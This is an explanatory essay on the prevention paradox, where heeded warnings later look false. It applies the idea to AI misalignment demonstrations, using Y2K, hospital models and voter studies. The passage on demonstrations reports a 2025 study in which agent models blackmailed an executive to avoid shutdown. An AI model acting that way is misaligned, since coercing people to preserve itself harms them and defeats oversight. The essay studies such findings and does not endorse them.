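# The prevention paradox in AI alignment: how fixing misbehavior can make earlier warnings look false

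## How a heeded warning comes to look false

The prevention paradox is the tendency for a successful fix to make the warning that prompted it look exaggerated. Someone warns of a harm, the people who can prevent it act on the warning, and the harm never comes. Some onlookers, seeing a warning but no harm, conclude that the danger was never real.

The best-known case is the Y2K bug. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments repaired their systems, few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the threat had been a hoax or badly exaggerated. *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes this belief to the public not knowing how much work had gone into the repairs, and adds that people who warn about AI now face the resulting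 distrust.

The same pattern could arise in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Researchers publish an experiment in which a model does something alarming. The developer changes the training, and the next model passes the same test. Someone who reads the paper later sees an alarming result, but the current product behaves well. Whether such readers conclude that the warning was false, as in the Y2K case, is an empirical question, and so is whether they would be wrong.

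### One phrase, several meanings

The phrase "prevention paradox" originally referred to a different observation, that a measure can do a population a great deal of good while doing very little for each person who takes part. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced it in *Strategy of prevention* (1981), an article on heart disease. He illustrated it with Down's syndrome. In the figures he used, the risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000 for mothers aged 40 to 44. But women under 30 had 78% of all babies, so they had 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome, while mothers of 40 and over had only 13%. A program that reaches only the high-risk group therefore misses most cases, and one that reaches everybody spends most of its effort on people who would have been fine.

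Public-health writers still use the term this way, but for different halves of the idea. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* uses it to mean that most of a disease's burden can come from people at low or moderate risk, with alcohol as the example. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* uses it to mean the small benefit to each individual and the weak public support that follows.

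Rose's paradox doesn't require anyone to misjudge the past. A driver can accept that seat belts save lives and still find wearing one a nuisance, because the driver's own chance of needing it is small. Rose did notice the related problem that preventive medicine earns few grateful patients because its successes are non-events, but he didn't call that the prevention paradox. Others have since come close to using the name that way. *The paradox of prevention*, a public-health essay, says that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens."

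In the spring of 2020, the term "prevention paradox" took on a new meaning. Christian Drosten, the virologist who became the public face of Germany's response to COVID-19, complained in an interview relayed by the health news site CodeBlue that Germans could see their hospitals were not overwhelmed and so "don't understand why their shops have to shut." He called this the prevention paradox and said that people should look at New York or Spain. *The 'prevention paradox'* (Munshi, 2020), a newspaper column from that May, describes a version close to Rose's, in which the nation's health benefits greatly while many individuals notice only how the restrictions hurt them. It becomes Drosten's version if those individuals also conclude that the threat must have been small.

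Stricter writers prefer "preparedness paradox" for what Drosten described, with some reason, although that phrase has also changed meaning. In July 1949, at a congressional hearing about a toll crossing of San Francisco Bay, General Omar Bradley used it for a budgeting problem in which paying for military readiness could bankrupt the country, but the army could not do its job without the spending. The term now refers to the mistake of treating limited damage as proof that the preparations were unnecessary, when in fact the preparations limited the damage.

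Sociologists have an older term for the causal half of the story. A self-defeating prophecy, which Robert Merton called a "suicidal prophecy" in 1936, is a belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it untrue. The opposite is a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as a bank run, in which depositors who fear that a bank is insolvent make it so by withdrawing their money. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds that a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if at least some of the people involved also misread what caused the outcome, as when the depositors believe that the bank was insolvent all along.

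Biggs sets the suicidal kind aside for lack of space, but his scheme carries over without much trouble. What happens is this:

1. Engineers believe that a system will fail.
2. They therefore repair it.
3. Because of the repair, it does not fail.

In the onlookers' version, the system was sound from the start. The engineers wrongly believe that it will fail and repair it, and it keeps running, as it would have without the repair. The visible events are the same in both versions. The versions differ only in what would have happened if nobody had believed the engineers, which nobody saw.

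Biggs says that misreading a self-fulfilling prophecy is not unreasonable, since beliefs very often do just follow the facts. It is also not unreasonable to mistake a heeded warning for a false one, because some warnings are false and some repairs are pointless. Citing the prevention paradox whenever a prediction fails doesn't prove that the warning was right. The term applies only where the fix helped prevent the harm, and that has to be shown separately. A warning can also be partly right, if the danger was real but much smaller than claimed.

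The economist Alex Tabarrok calls this pattern the prophet's paradox in a paper on pandemic preparedness that the journal *Public Choice* published online in April 2025. He writes in *The Prophet's Paradox*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." A critic of the paper had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as an example of a predicted disaster that never happened. Tabarrok replies that one reason it never happened was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which governments cut the chemicals responsible.

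Tabarrok focuses on how this affects politicians. If voters do not reward officials for avoiding a disaster, officials gain more from managing emergencies than from preventing them. He sees that attitude in Britain's plans from before COVID-19, which the official inquiry faulted for concentrating more on the disease's impact than on preventing its spread. The paper's abstract, which he posted on Marginal Revolution as *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), attributes the poor response to ordinary incentives, including short-sighted voters and fear of blame, rather than to bad individual leaders. The economics blog Conversable Economist, discussing the paper in *Prepping for the Next Pandemic* (2025), suggests warehouses of rotting N95 masks as a symbol of the result.

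As a general rule, Tabarrok's sentence is a little too strong. A prophet who is believed loses credit only if people act on the warning and the action works. If everybody believes the prophet and the remedy fails, the prophet will get plenty of credit. The ozone critic is also just one person, so the anecdote illustrates the mechanism without showing how common it is. Tabarrok does add that successful prevention can erode trust in the people who called for it, which makes the next prevention harder. Successful prevention can also leave us knowing less about the threat, as the philosopher Maarten Boudry pointed out early in the pandemic in *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it*.

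From here on, "prevention paradox" has the meaning given in the opening sentence, and "preparedness paradox" means the same thing. Rose used "prevention paradox" to mean something else.

### Language models, demonstrations and fixes

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer starts with a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, and tunes those numbers on enormous quantities of writing until the network is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The resulting model can produce almost any kind of text, including kinds that nobody wants. Developers then do alignment training, in which they show the model examples of good conduct, or have people or other models score its answers, and adjust the numbers again to make approved behavior more likely. Many developers then connect the model to tools such as an email account or a command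 line and let it work through a long task by itself. A model working this way is called an agent.

Engineers don't write a model's behavior line by line, and researchers cannot yet reliably infer it from the model's weights. With Y2K, by contrast, a programmer could open a file and point to the two-digit year. Most evidence about a model's behavior comes from running it and watching what it does. Because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, that evidence is usually a rate, such as the number of runs out of a hundred in which the model showed a given behavior.

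A misalignment demonstration is a published experiment in which an AI model acts against its developers' or users' intentions. Researchers typically invent a situation, run the model through it many times and count how often it misbehaves. The demonstration with the best-documented history is the 2025 blackmail study, in which models working as agents inside a fictional company threatened an executive to avoid being shut down. Researchers call this agentic misalignment, meaning that a model working as an autonomous agent chooses to act harmfully against its operator's interests.

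A fix is any change to training or deployment meant to stop a demonstrated misbehavior. The developer might add training examples in which the model handles such situations well, rewrite the model's standing instructions, add a monitor that blocks certain actions, or remove the model's access to email. The choice matters for the prevention paradox because it affects how easily people can check the original warning later. A monitor leaves the model unchanged, so anyone with the right access can switch the monitor off and see whether the misbehavior returns. Retraining changes the model's weights, so the old tendency may survive only in the earlier copy of the model, which people can test only if the developer has kept it and lets them use it.

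### Three claims inside one demonstration

People who argue over whether a demonstration was "real" are often arguing about different claims, and it helps to name three of them.

The *scenario claim* is that a particular model behaves a certain way in a particular scenario. It is an experimental result that other researchers can check by running the same model through the same scenario and counting again how often the behavior occurs.

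The *harm claim* is that the model would have caused harm in use if everybody had ignored the warning. This counterfactual harm is much harder to establish, and researchers can prove the scenario claim beyond doubt without settling it. For the harm claim to be true, real users would have to put the model in situations that resemble the invented one in the ways that matter, the model would need the access to do damage, and no person or software could catch it in time.

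The *method claim* is that current training methods tend to produce failures of this sort. Safety researchers often care about this claim most, because any flaw in the methods will carry over to the next, more capable model. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) is an example, as its title suggests. It cites simulated scenarios from the AI company Anthropic among the reasons to ask whether existing safety frameworks account for the way optimization, autonomy and strategic reasoning interact. Someone could accept all of that and still doubt that any particular model would ever have hurt anyone.

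A fix affects each of these differently. The scenario claim is not true of the new model, which no longer behaves that way, but it remains true of the old one. Someone who runs the scenario on the new model and gets a refusal has not refuted the original paper. It is easy to think otherwise, since a company may sell both models under nearly the same name.

Once a model is fixed, it is hard to test the claim that it would have caused harm. Nobody will run the unfixed version among millions of users for several years to see what happens. The only direct record covers the time between the model's release and its fix, and a short period without incident is weak evidence about a rare event. Sceptics lose evidence too, because if the scenario was contrived and the unfixed model would have gone years without incident, that record would have been their best argument.

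A successful fix leaves open whether the training methods are flawed. It shows that developers can train away this failure once somebody has found and described it. An optimist will take that as good news about the methods in general, because it suggests that testing reveals failures and that removing them is manageable. A pessimist will suspect that the developer has taught the model to pass one test, and that the same methods will keep producing failures that no test covers. They disagree about whether the correction extends beyond the situations in the training data, and neither the original demonstration nor a clean result on the same scenario can settle that.

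Rose made another argument, separate from his paradox, that applies here. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing sick people with healthy ones would lead doctors to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. A cause that everyone shares can't explain why some people get sick and others don't. The large AI developers use broadly similar training methods, so comparing one company's model with another's mostly shows the effects of the differences in their training. To find out what the shared methods do, someone has to deliberately train a model differently or leave the fix out.

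## What a quiet outcome shows after a fix

Suppose an observer knows only that there was a warning, a fix and a quiet outcome. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives how much the observer should lower the probability that the warning is true. Let p be the probability, before anything happens, that the warning is true, meaning that the danger it describes is real. Let h be the probability of harm if the danger is real and nobody does anything. Let e be the fraction of those harms that the fix prevents, so e = 0.9 means it prevents nine out of ten. Assume that if the warning is false, there is no harm with or without the fix.

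If the warning is true and people apply the fix, harm still comes with probability h(1 − e), so the outcome is quiet with probability 1 − h(1 − e). If the warning is false, the outcome is certain to be quiet. The probability that the warning is true, given a quiet outcome, is the probability of "true and quiet" divided by the total probability of "quiet":

p(1 − h(1 − e)) / [p(1 − h(1 − e)) + 1 − p]

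Suppose there are a hundred warnings, of which fifty are true (p = 0.5). Without a fix, a true warning leads to harm 80% of the time (h = 0.8), and the fix prevents 90% of that harm (e = 0.9). If people apply the fix in all hundred cases, harm still occurs in 8% of the true cases, which is four of them. That leaves 46 true warnings and 50 false ones with quiet outcomes, so a warning followed by quiet has a 46 in 96 chance of being true, or about 0.48, which is only slightly below the original 0.5.

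An onlooker who forgets about the fix expects harm in forty of the fifty true cases. On that view only ten true warnings would end quietly, against fifty false ones, and the probability drops to 10 in 60. Here are the results for four beliefs about the fix, with p and h unchanged:

| Belief about the fix | Chance of quiet if the warning is true | Probability that the warning is true, after quiet |
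|---|---|---|
| It did nothing, or there was no fix (e = 0) | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| It had an even chance of working (e = 0.9) or doing nothing (e = 0) | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| It prevents nine harms in ten (e = 0.9) | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| It is perfect (e = 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The gap between 0.48 and 0.17 illustrates the prevention paradox. The forgetful onlooker's answer of 0.17 would be correct if nobody had done anything.

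Someone who doesn't know whether the fix worked ends up at 0.36. Their confidence in the warning has dropped a good deal even though they made no mistake, so a drop after a quiet outcome is not by itself a sign of bias. Two careful people can disagree about the warning after the same quiet year because they disagree about e.

If a real danger has only a 5% chance (h) of causing harm in the period people watch, a quiet period without a fix lowers the probability that the warning is true from 0.5 to 0.49. The time between a model's release and its fix can be such a period.

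### The warner who cannot lose

The bottom row of the table is a problem for anyone who defends people who give warnings. If the fix is perfect, the formula reduces to p for any values of p and h, so a quiet outcome cannot count against the warning. A consultant could warn an office about a computer virus that doesn't exist, sell it protective software, and then credit the software for the healthy machines. If a machine did fail, he would call that proof of the virus. A sceptic is right to object that his warning has become unfalsifiable.

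A quiet outcome after a fix never makes a warning more probable than it was before, because the factor 1 − h(1 − e) is never greater than 1. The consultant therefore can't use the quiet outcome as evidence that his warning was right. If the virus had a probability of 0.05 before the quiet outcome, it has a probability of at most 0.05 afterward.

A circular version of the consultant's claim is harder to spot. Someone who is certain of the danger and gives the fix an even chance of working should raise that probability from 0.5 to 0.82 after a quiet outcome, because quiet is much more likely if the fix works. That inference is fine if the certainty is justified. But the same person cannot then cite the fix's success as evidence that the danger was real, because they assumed the danger when they inferred the success.

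To avoid this problem, people need evidence about e that doesn't come from the quiet outcome. A Y2K engineer could set a test computer's clock forward and watch the old program fail and the repaired one run. An AI developer can put the old and new models through the same scenario and compare how often each misbehaves. This measures the fix's effect in the test, but e is its effect on harm in use. A developer who treats the two as equal may set e too high and then count the quiet outcome too little against the original warning.

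### Cases that nobody fixed

A comparison case is one in which people faced the same supposed danger and did not apply the fix, such as a country that did little about Y2K or a model trained without the correction. For these cases e is zero, so a quiet outcome counts heavily against the warning. If the warning is true, each case has a 0.2 chance of a quiet outcome, and the chance of three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. Three quiet comparison cases therefore lower the warning's probability from 0.5 to just under 0.01. Comparison cases can also support the warning, which a quiet outcome after a fix can never do. If one unfixed case suffers the predicted harm, the warning is certainly true under the assumptions above, and in practice it becomes much more probable.

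A comparison case is weaker evidence if fixes made elsewhere may also have protected it. An unvaccinated child in a vaccinated class is less likely to catch measles, so the child's good health is weak evidence about how dangerous measles is. Suppose that each of the three comparison cases had an even chance of being fully protected by other people's fixes. The chance of a quiet outcome in each, if the warning is true, rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The chance of three in a row is then 0.216, and the probability that the warning is true ends at about 0.18. Pushing it below 0.01 would take nine such cases, where three were enough before.

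That calculation treats the three cases as independently protected or unprotected. If they share a source of protection, such as a single supplier who repaired everybody's software or nobody's, the probability falls only to about a third, and the three cases provide little more evidence than one would.

Spillover can only weaken the evidence that a quiet comparison case provides against a warning. A warner can therefore abuse it, as they can the claim that a fix worked perfectly, by asserting afterward that the comparison cases were secretly protected too. Anyone who claims spillover has to explain how the protection reached the comparison case.

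### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Economists argued about this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern held that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because a published forecast would change what people did and so change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can allow for its own influence. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the modern field, sets out the argument, which requires only that the outcome respond to the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose the real risk is 50% if an official announces no risk, because nobody takes precautions, and 10% if the official announces certain disaster. As the announced risk rises from 0 to 100%, the real risk moves smoothly from 50% to 10%, so the two must be equal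 at some point, and an official who announces that figure will be right.

Matching the outcome that follows once people act on it is a poor goal for a warning. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, with doctors who treat in proportion to a risk score. A score that matches the risk after treatment might settle at 30%. The doctors then treat the patient more mildly than a 50% risk would warrant, and the risk stays at 30%. The forecast is accurate, but the patient would have been better off with a higher one that didn't come true.

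*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought into machine learning the idea of performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Developers ordinarily measure a model's error on a fixed body of data, but the paper lets the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using the model, and the model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ).

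They then studied what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on the data that result from using the previous version. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use gives the same model back. They proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. They also showed that retraining can fail to reach one if any one of these conditions is missing.

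*Performative Prediction* includes a case where retraining fails in a way that resembles a heeded warning. The forecast is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 (no harm) if the forecast is at least one half and 1 (harm) if it is lower. A forecast of harm makes people act, so no harm occurs. The forecaster retrains on that outcome and forecasts no harm, people stop acting, and the harm arrives. The forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely. The forecaster makes the same error as the onlooker at 0.17, treating the last outcome as though nobody had acted on the forecast. The paper is about predictive models, and applying it to warnings is an analogy, but a government that cuts its flood defenses after every dry decade would follow the same sequence.

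Perdomo and colleagues propose judging a model by its performative risk, and looking for models that are stable or, better, that have the lowest such risk. Later researchers have refined the retraining. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a version that slows the updates to prevent large jumps between successive models.

A stable model has its own unfalsifiability problem, because the data it produces give no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers. A better model may exist, but the current model's data do not in general show how another would perform once people acted on it. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes however people react, even when the reaction jumps. He also constructs a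 case in which the forecasts pass every such test of accuracy but explain none of the variation in outcomes. Matching outcomes is therefore a bad test of a forecast that people act on, since a useful warning may fail it and a useless forecast may pass.

None of this recovers h. A model with low performative risk predicts well in the world its predictions helped create, but a dispute over a past warning is about what would have happened if nobody had acted on it.

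### Hospital models that appear to get worse

Medical researchers want to know what would have happened without treatment because it matters for patient care. A prognostic model is a program that uses a patient's records to estimate the risk of some outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts septic shock by forecasting dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians see a high risk, give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. When the hospital later compares forecasts with outcomes, the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

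Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) named the problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. They argue that the more effective a model and the treatments it prompts are, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026, preprint) measured the illusion by simulation in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They took a published hospital model and altered the records as if clinicians had responded to its alarms. They varied how often an alarm led to treatment and how often treatment prevented the bad outcome (the role of e above). As both approached 100%, the standard measures of accuracy fell sharply, although the model and its real predictive ability had not changed. In another simulation, raising the probability of treatment by 0.16 made the share of alarms that proved correct look about 65% worse than it was.

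Doctors' responses to alarms did not affect one measure, the share of patients without an alarm who stayed well, because doctors had no alarm to act on in those cases (Ansari and colleagues assume that the model influences doctors only through alarms). Outcomes are therefore a fair test of reassurances but not of warnings, since a forecaster who raises an alarm may never find out whether it was needed.

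The practical danger is that a hospital will refit the model to outcomes that treatment has already improved. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues discuss a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that doctors can make less likely with aspirin. Women with high scores get aspirin, and fewer of them fall ill. If the hospital refits the score to those results, the new score will underestimate the risk for the next women with the same characteristics, who may then go without aspirin.

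Researchers disagree about what to do instead. Lenert and colleagues propose modeling the treatments along with the outcome and monitoring the model's performance closely, and they caution that refitting may not always be the most effective response. In a reply, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* (2019), Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues agree about the monitoring but say that modeling treatments directly is not enough. They want to use the model to answer an explicitly counterfactual question, "what is the risk of outcome for this individual if we do not intervene?", which is h for one patient. Ansari and colleagues would estimate the treatment's effect separately and use it to work out how many of the patients would have fallen ill without the alarms. This recovered the true accuracy in their simulations. In a real hospital, it works only if no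 unrecorded factor influenced both who got treatment and who fell ill, which nobody can test.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposes the more direct approach of a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score, and notes that choosing the group at random would make it resemble a clinical trial. Those patients lose whatever benefit the score brings. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer that having no such group can be worse, because an inaccurate score then affects everybody. They prove that with a group of the right size, total costs need grow only in proportion to N to the power 2/3 for a population of N, so the cost per person shrinks as the population grows. They also say that hospitals can't simply use patients who got a score and went untreated, because doctors usually have reasons for not treating someone. Similarly,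 a country or company that skips a fix may have had less to fear.

Spillover can affect even a proper hold-out group. I.M. Matters (2023), a publication for internal-medicine doctors, reported a simulation study in which predictive models in intensive care could impair their own performance and one another's. A patient held out from one model may still receive care that another model has changed.

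*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified case with two groups of patients, in which doctors who previously treated nobody start treating the group that a model predicts is at high risk. In this case, the new policy has helped if the model becomes worse at telling the groups apart, and has done harm if the model becomes better at it. The paper also shows that a model whose predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after its introduction has changed nothing, and so was useless for deciding on treatment.

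This is the formal counterpart of the heeded warning that looks false, and it holds only because van Amsterdam and colleagues specify in advance who got treatment before and after the model was deployed. Without that information, a fall in accuracy could also mean that the model was bad. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest checking how closely clinicians followed the model's recommendations, because if they followed them closely, apparent failure could be a sign of success. But the consultant with the imaginary virus could make the same claim about an office that installed all his software, so the hospital also needs independent evidence that the treatment works.

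## How people judge a harm that was prevented

The onlooker who forgot about the fix and ended at 0.17 was hypothetical, but psychologists have run experiments on how real people judge a costly precaution once the danger has passed. Political scientists have looked for the same judgment in election results. Some results fit the prevention paradox and others point the other way, partly because the researchers asked different questions. One person can think that a repair was a good decision, that it was bigger than necessary, and that the engineer who demanded it was exaggerating.

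### Successful precautions that look excessive

The most direct evidence comes from three online experiments with American adults, reported in *If it works we didn't need it* (Kominsky, Reardon and Bonawitz, 2021). Every participant read two stories. In one, a dam might fail, and the town below it carries out an expensive construction project that displaces half the residents. In the other, a power company imposes rolling blackouts during the hottest weeks of the year to avoid destructive wildfires. Participants rated each precaution before and after learning how the story ended, on a scale from 0 ("didn't do enough") through 50 ("appropriate response") to 100 ("complete overreaction").

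Kominsky and colleagues compared two accounts of how people imagine what might have happened. Both hold that people sample a few possibilities because they can't consider them all. Under *utility-weighted sampling*, the sample leans toward extreme outcomes, even unlikely ones. Someone who hears that a dam has a 5% chance of collapsing will very probably picture the collapse, and construction to prevent it will look justified. Under *norm-weighted sampling*, the sample leans toward outcomes that are both likely and good, which is roughly what people think ought to happen. The same person will hardly ever picture the collapse, and the construction will look like a waste. Norm-weighted sampling would produce something like the prevention paradox by itself, because people would leave out the disaster that the precaution averted.

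In the first experiment, different groups of the 320 participants read that the risk was high or low, that the disaster did or did not happen, and that the ending was or was not a direct result of the precaution. The second experiment, with 321 participants, replaced the last of these conditions with whether the precaution was meant to prevent the disaster or only to limit the damage. This change in purpose had no detectable effect on the ratings, but the outcome did, with an average rating of 42.0 after a disaster and 56.9 after a good outcome. Even when the risk had been high, participants rated a successful precaution significantly above 50. Kominsky and colleagues conclude that a successful intervention will probably look like an overreaction, and that the results favor norm-weighted sampling.

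The ratings that participants gave beforehand complicate this conclusion. In the second experiment, they averaged 58.4 when the risk was high and 71.1 when it was low, or about 65 overall, so participants already thought the precautions excessive. After a success, the average fell by about eight points toward "appropriate". After a disaster, it fell by about 23. Participants therefore judged the precaution more excessive after a success than after a disaster, but less excessive than they had at the start. Part of the gap between success and disaster is also sensible, since a flood that gets past the construction is a reason to think the town should have done more.

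This finding supports the prevention paradox less strongly than the paper's title suggests. Participants disliked an expensive precaution from the start, and its success only partly changed their minds. If they had held its success against it, they should have judged it more harshly after a good outcome.

The experiments have other limitations. The researchers excluded participants who failed comprehension questions, as planned, but in the second experiment this removed 311 people, nearly half of the total. The rating scale was new, and it is unclear how participants understood ratings between 50 and 100. The stories had no objectively correct rating, so nobody can say whether 57 was too high. Kominsky and colleagues add that they did not vary the cost of the precaution, and that the disasters in their stories may not have been extreme enough to test utility-weighted sampling fairly.

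One result from the first experiment is more useful to people who give warnings. Participants thought a successful precaution was more appropriate when the story explained how it produced the good outcome. Ratings still stayed above 50, so the explanation did not remove the effect, but Kominsky and colleagues single it out as a clear way to make the judgment less harsh.

### Telling people what would have happened

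An obvious remedy for the prevention paradox is to tell people about the harm that would have happened without the precaution. The third experiment tested this with 481 participants. All of them read the high-risk stories, rated the precaution, read one more statement, and then rated the precaution again. Some statements described what would happen as a result of the precaution, and others described what would have happened without it.

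| What participants read before the second rating | Average change in rating |
|---|---|
| With the precaution, things go well | −4.2 |
| With the precaution, things go badly | −3.4 |
| Without it, harm would have happened | −3.3 |
| Without it, no harm would have happened | +4.8 |

People who learned that the precaution had been unnecessary moved about five points toward "complete overreaction". People who learned that it had averted a disaster moved 3.3 points the other way, but that change could be chance (p = 0.07) and was no larger than the change among people who read only about the precaution's results. Telling people what harm would have happened without the precaution therefore had no detectable effect of its own.

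The test made it hard for the remedy to show an effect, though, because every participant had just read that the risk was high. Telling them that the dam would have failed mostly repeated what they already knew, while telling them that it would have held gave them new information. Someone looking back on a heeded warning years later may have forgotten the risk or never known about it, and that person would also learn something from being told that the harm would have happened. Kominsky and colleagues did not test people in that position.

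It is also possible that some participants moved the slider in the direction the text suggested, without weighing the statements as evidence. Some statements were deliberately absurd, such as one in which the god Poseidon rises from the water, stops the dam from breaking and gives everyone free horses. How realistic a statement was made no detectable difference to its effect, though with about 40 people reading each version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

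The top two rows of the table are also puzzling. Good and bad outcomes produced ratings 15 points apart in the second experiment but almost the same change in the third, perhaps because the statements in the third read more like forecasts than reports of what happened. The outcome effect depends on details of the presentation that nobody has yet identified from these experiments.

### Voters who pay for the cure

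Tabarrok assumed, in his argument about pandemics, that voters do not reward officials for preventing disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they compared the incumbent party's share of the vote with federal spending there over the previous three years, treating disaster relief and preparedness separately. They controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous result in the county, the county's fixed characteristics and the national mood of each election.

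Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief won votes for the incumbent party. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, and they estimated the cost of one extra vote at about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage. The federal government seems to have responded to this incentive. Between 1985 and 2004, it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

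One of several explanations that Healy and Malhotra offer is that voters can't observe how bad a flood would have been without the levee, but can easily see what a relief check did for them. They found little support for three other possible reasons, which are that voters care mostly about the period just before an election, that the benefits of preparedness come after the official has left, and that small projects go unnoticed. Voters ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and they ignored large projects as well as small ones. Healy and Malhotra found partial support for the idea that people prefer money in their own pockets to public goods, since relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals.

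The study did not directly test whether voters undervalue prevention because they can't see what would have happened without it. The result about payments does not show whether this explanation is right or whether voters simply prefer private benefits. A check is private money, and voters can easily work out what they would have had without it, so both explanations predict that they will reward it. Preparedness spending on individuals might have separated the two, but it made up only 0.4% of the total, too little for a reliable estimate.

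Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters care only about relief. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69% said government should prioritize prevention over relief, while 20% preferred relief. Each respondent also judged four versions of a governor seeking re-election, which varied in whether the governor had increased spending on prevention or on relief. The descriptions mentioned the cost in taxes and in cuts to other programs. Increasing prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending did.

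Survey respondents may give answers that sound responsible, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state ballot measures on disaster prevention from 1990 to 2022. They found twelve. Legislatures had put eleven of them before voters at general elections, and voters approved 82% of those eleven, compared with 75% of all measures that reached the ballot the same way over a similar period. The sample is small, and politicians may have picked favorable moments, such as the aftermath of a flood, but the results don't suggest that voters dislike prevention.

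The two studies can both be right. Respondents in the survey read what the governor had spent and on what. In an actual election, few voters know that a levee has been strengthened, but relief trucks appear on television. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), a news report on a separate study, likewise attributes opposition to missing information or misconceptions about the benefits of preparedness, rather than to inexperience with disasters. Healy and Malhotra also offer suggestive evidence from Project Impact, a federal program that gave conspicuous grants for preparedness to 57 communities in the late 1990s. The change in the Democratic share of the vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points better for the party in those counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain that.

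Neither study isolates the judgment at the center of the prevention paradox, which is whether a prevented danger was ever real. Gilens and colleagues asked people what they want governments to spend, before any particular disaster had been averted. Healy and Malhotra measured votes, which depend on many things besides whether voters think an old danger was real. The studies' disagreement does suggest that people may fail to reward prevention because they haven't seen it, without believing it was pointless.

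Visible harm also fades from memory. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. Part of the drop comes from counting people's top two priorities in the first survey and only their top concern in the second, but that difference probably doesn't explain all of it.

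### Blame when prevention fails

An official deciding whether to act on a warning also has to consider the blame for not acting. In *A policy maker's dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther, 2011), people rated how likely various terrorist attacks were and how much blame the government would deserve for not stopping each one. Among 111 Princeton students, blame was higher for an attack with a hijacked airplane (3.50 on a scale from 0 to 6) than for one with a truck bomb (2.90), even though the students thought the truck bomb more likely. Across students, blame and perceived likelihood were almost uncorrelated. In a later study with 115 adults, blame for twelve kinds of attack had a correlation of 0.91 with how severe people thought each attack would be.

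McGraw and colleagues then showed some of another 180 adults a ranking of the twelve attacks by likelihood. They attributed the ranking to risk experts but had compiled it from the judgments of 20 ordinary respondents. The ranking seemed to help when people were setting budget priorities. The correlation between an attack's rank and its priority rose from about zero to 0.67, although with only twelve attacks the evidence for the change is weak. The ranking made no difference when people were assigning blame for an attack that had happened.

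As in the third dam experiment, information about risk may change what people want done beforehand, but they make little use of it when judging afterward. McGraw and colleagues' results show that a policy maker who ignores a warning and turns out to be wrong should expect blame in proportion to the damage, and that pointing out how unlikely the damage was will not help much. The results can't show that blame outweighs credit, because the study did not measure how much credit people give for an attack that never took place.

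Fischhoff and others reported in 2005 that, after a year without an attack, people remembered their earlier forecasts of terrorism as less alarming than they had been. If the public forgets how afraid it was, someone whose warning is on record will look unusually alarmist, even if most people agreed at the time.

### Credit for the fix, doubt about the warning

Outcome bias, a well-known finding about how people judge decisions, seems to contradict the prevention paradox. Baron and Hershey reported in 1988 that people rate the same decision as better when it turns out well than when it turns out badly. Their first experiment had 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), repeated it with 692 and had each person judge only one outcome, whereas the original participants had judged both. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*,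 an entry in a database of replications, records this as a successful replication. If people judge a fix the same way, it should look wise when no harm follows.

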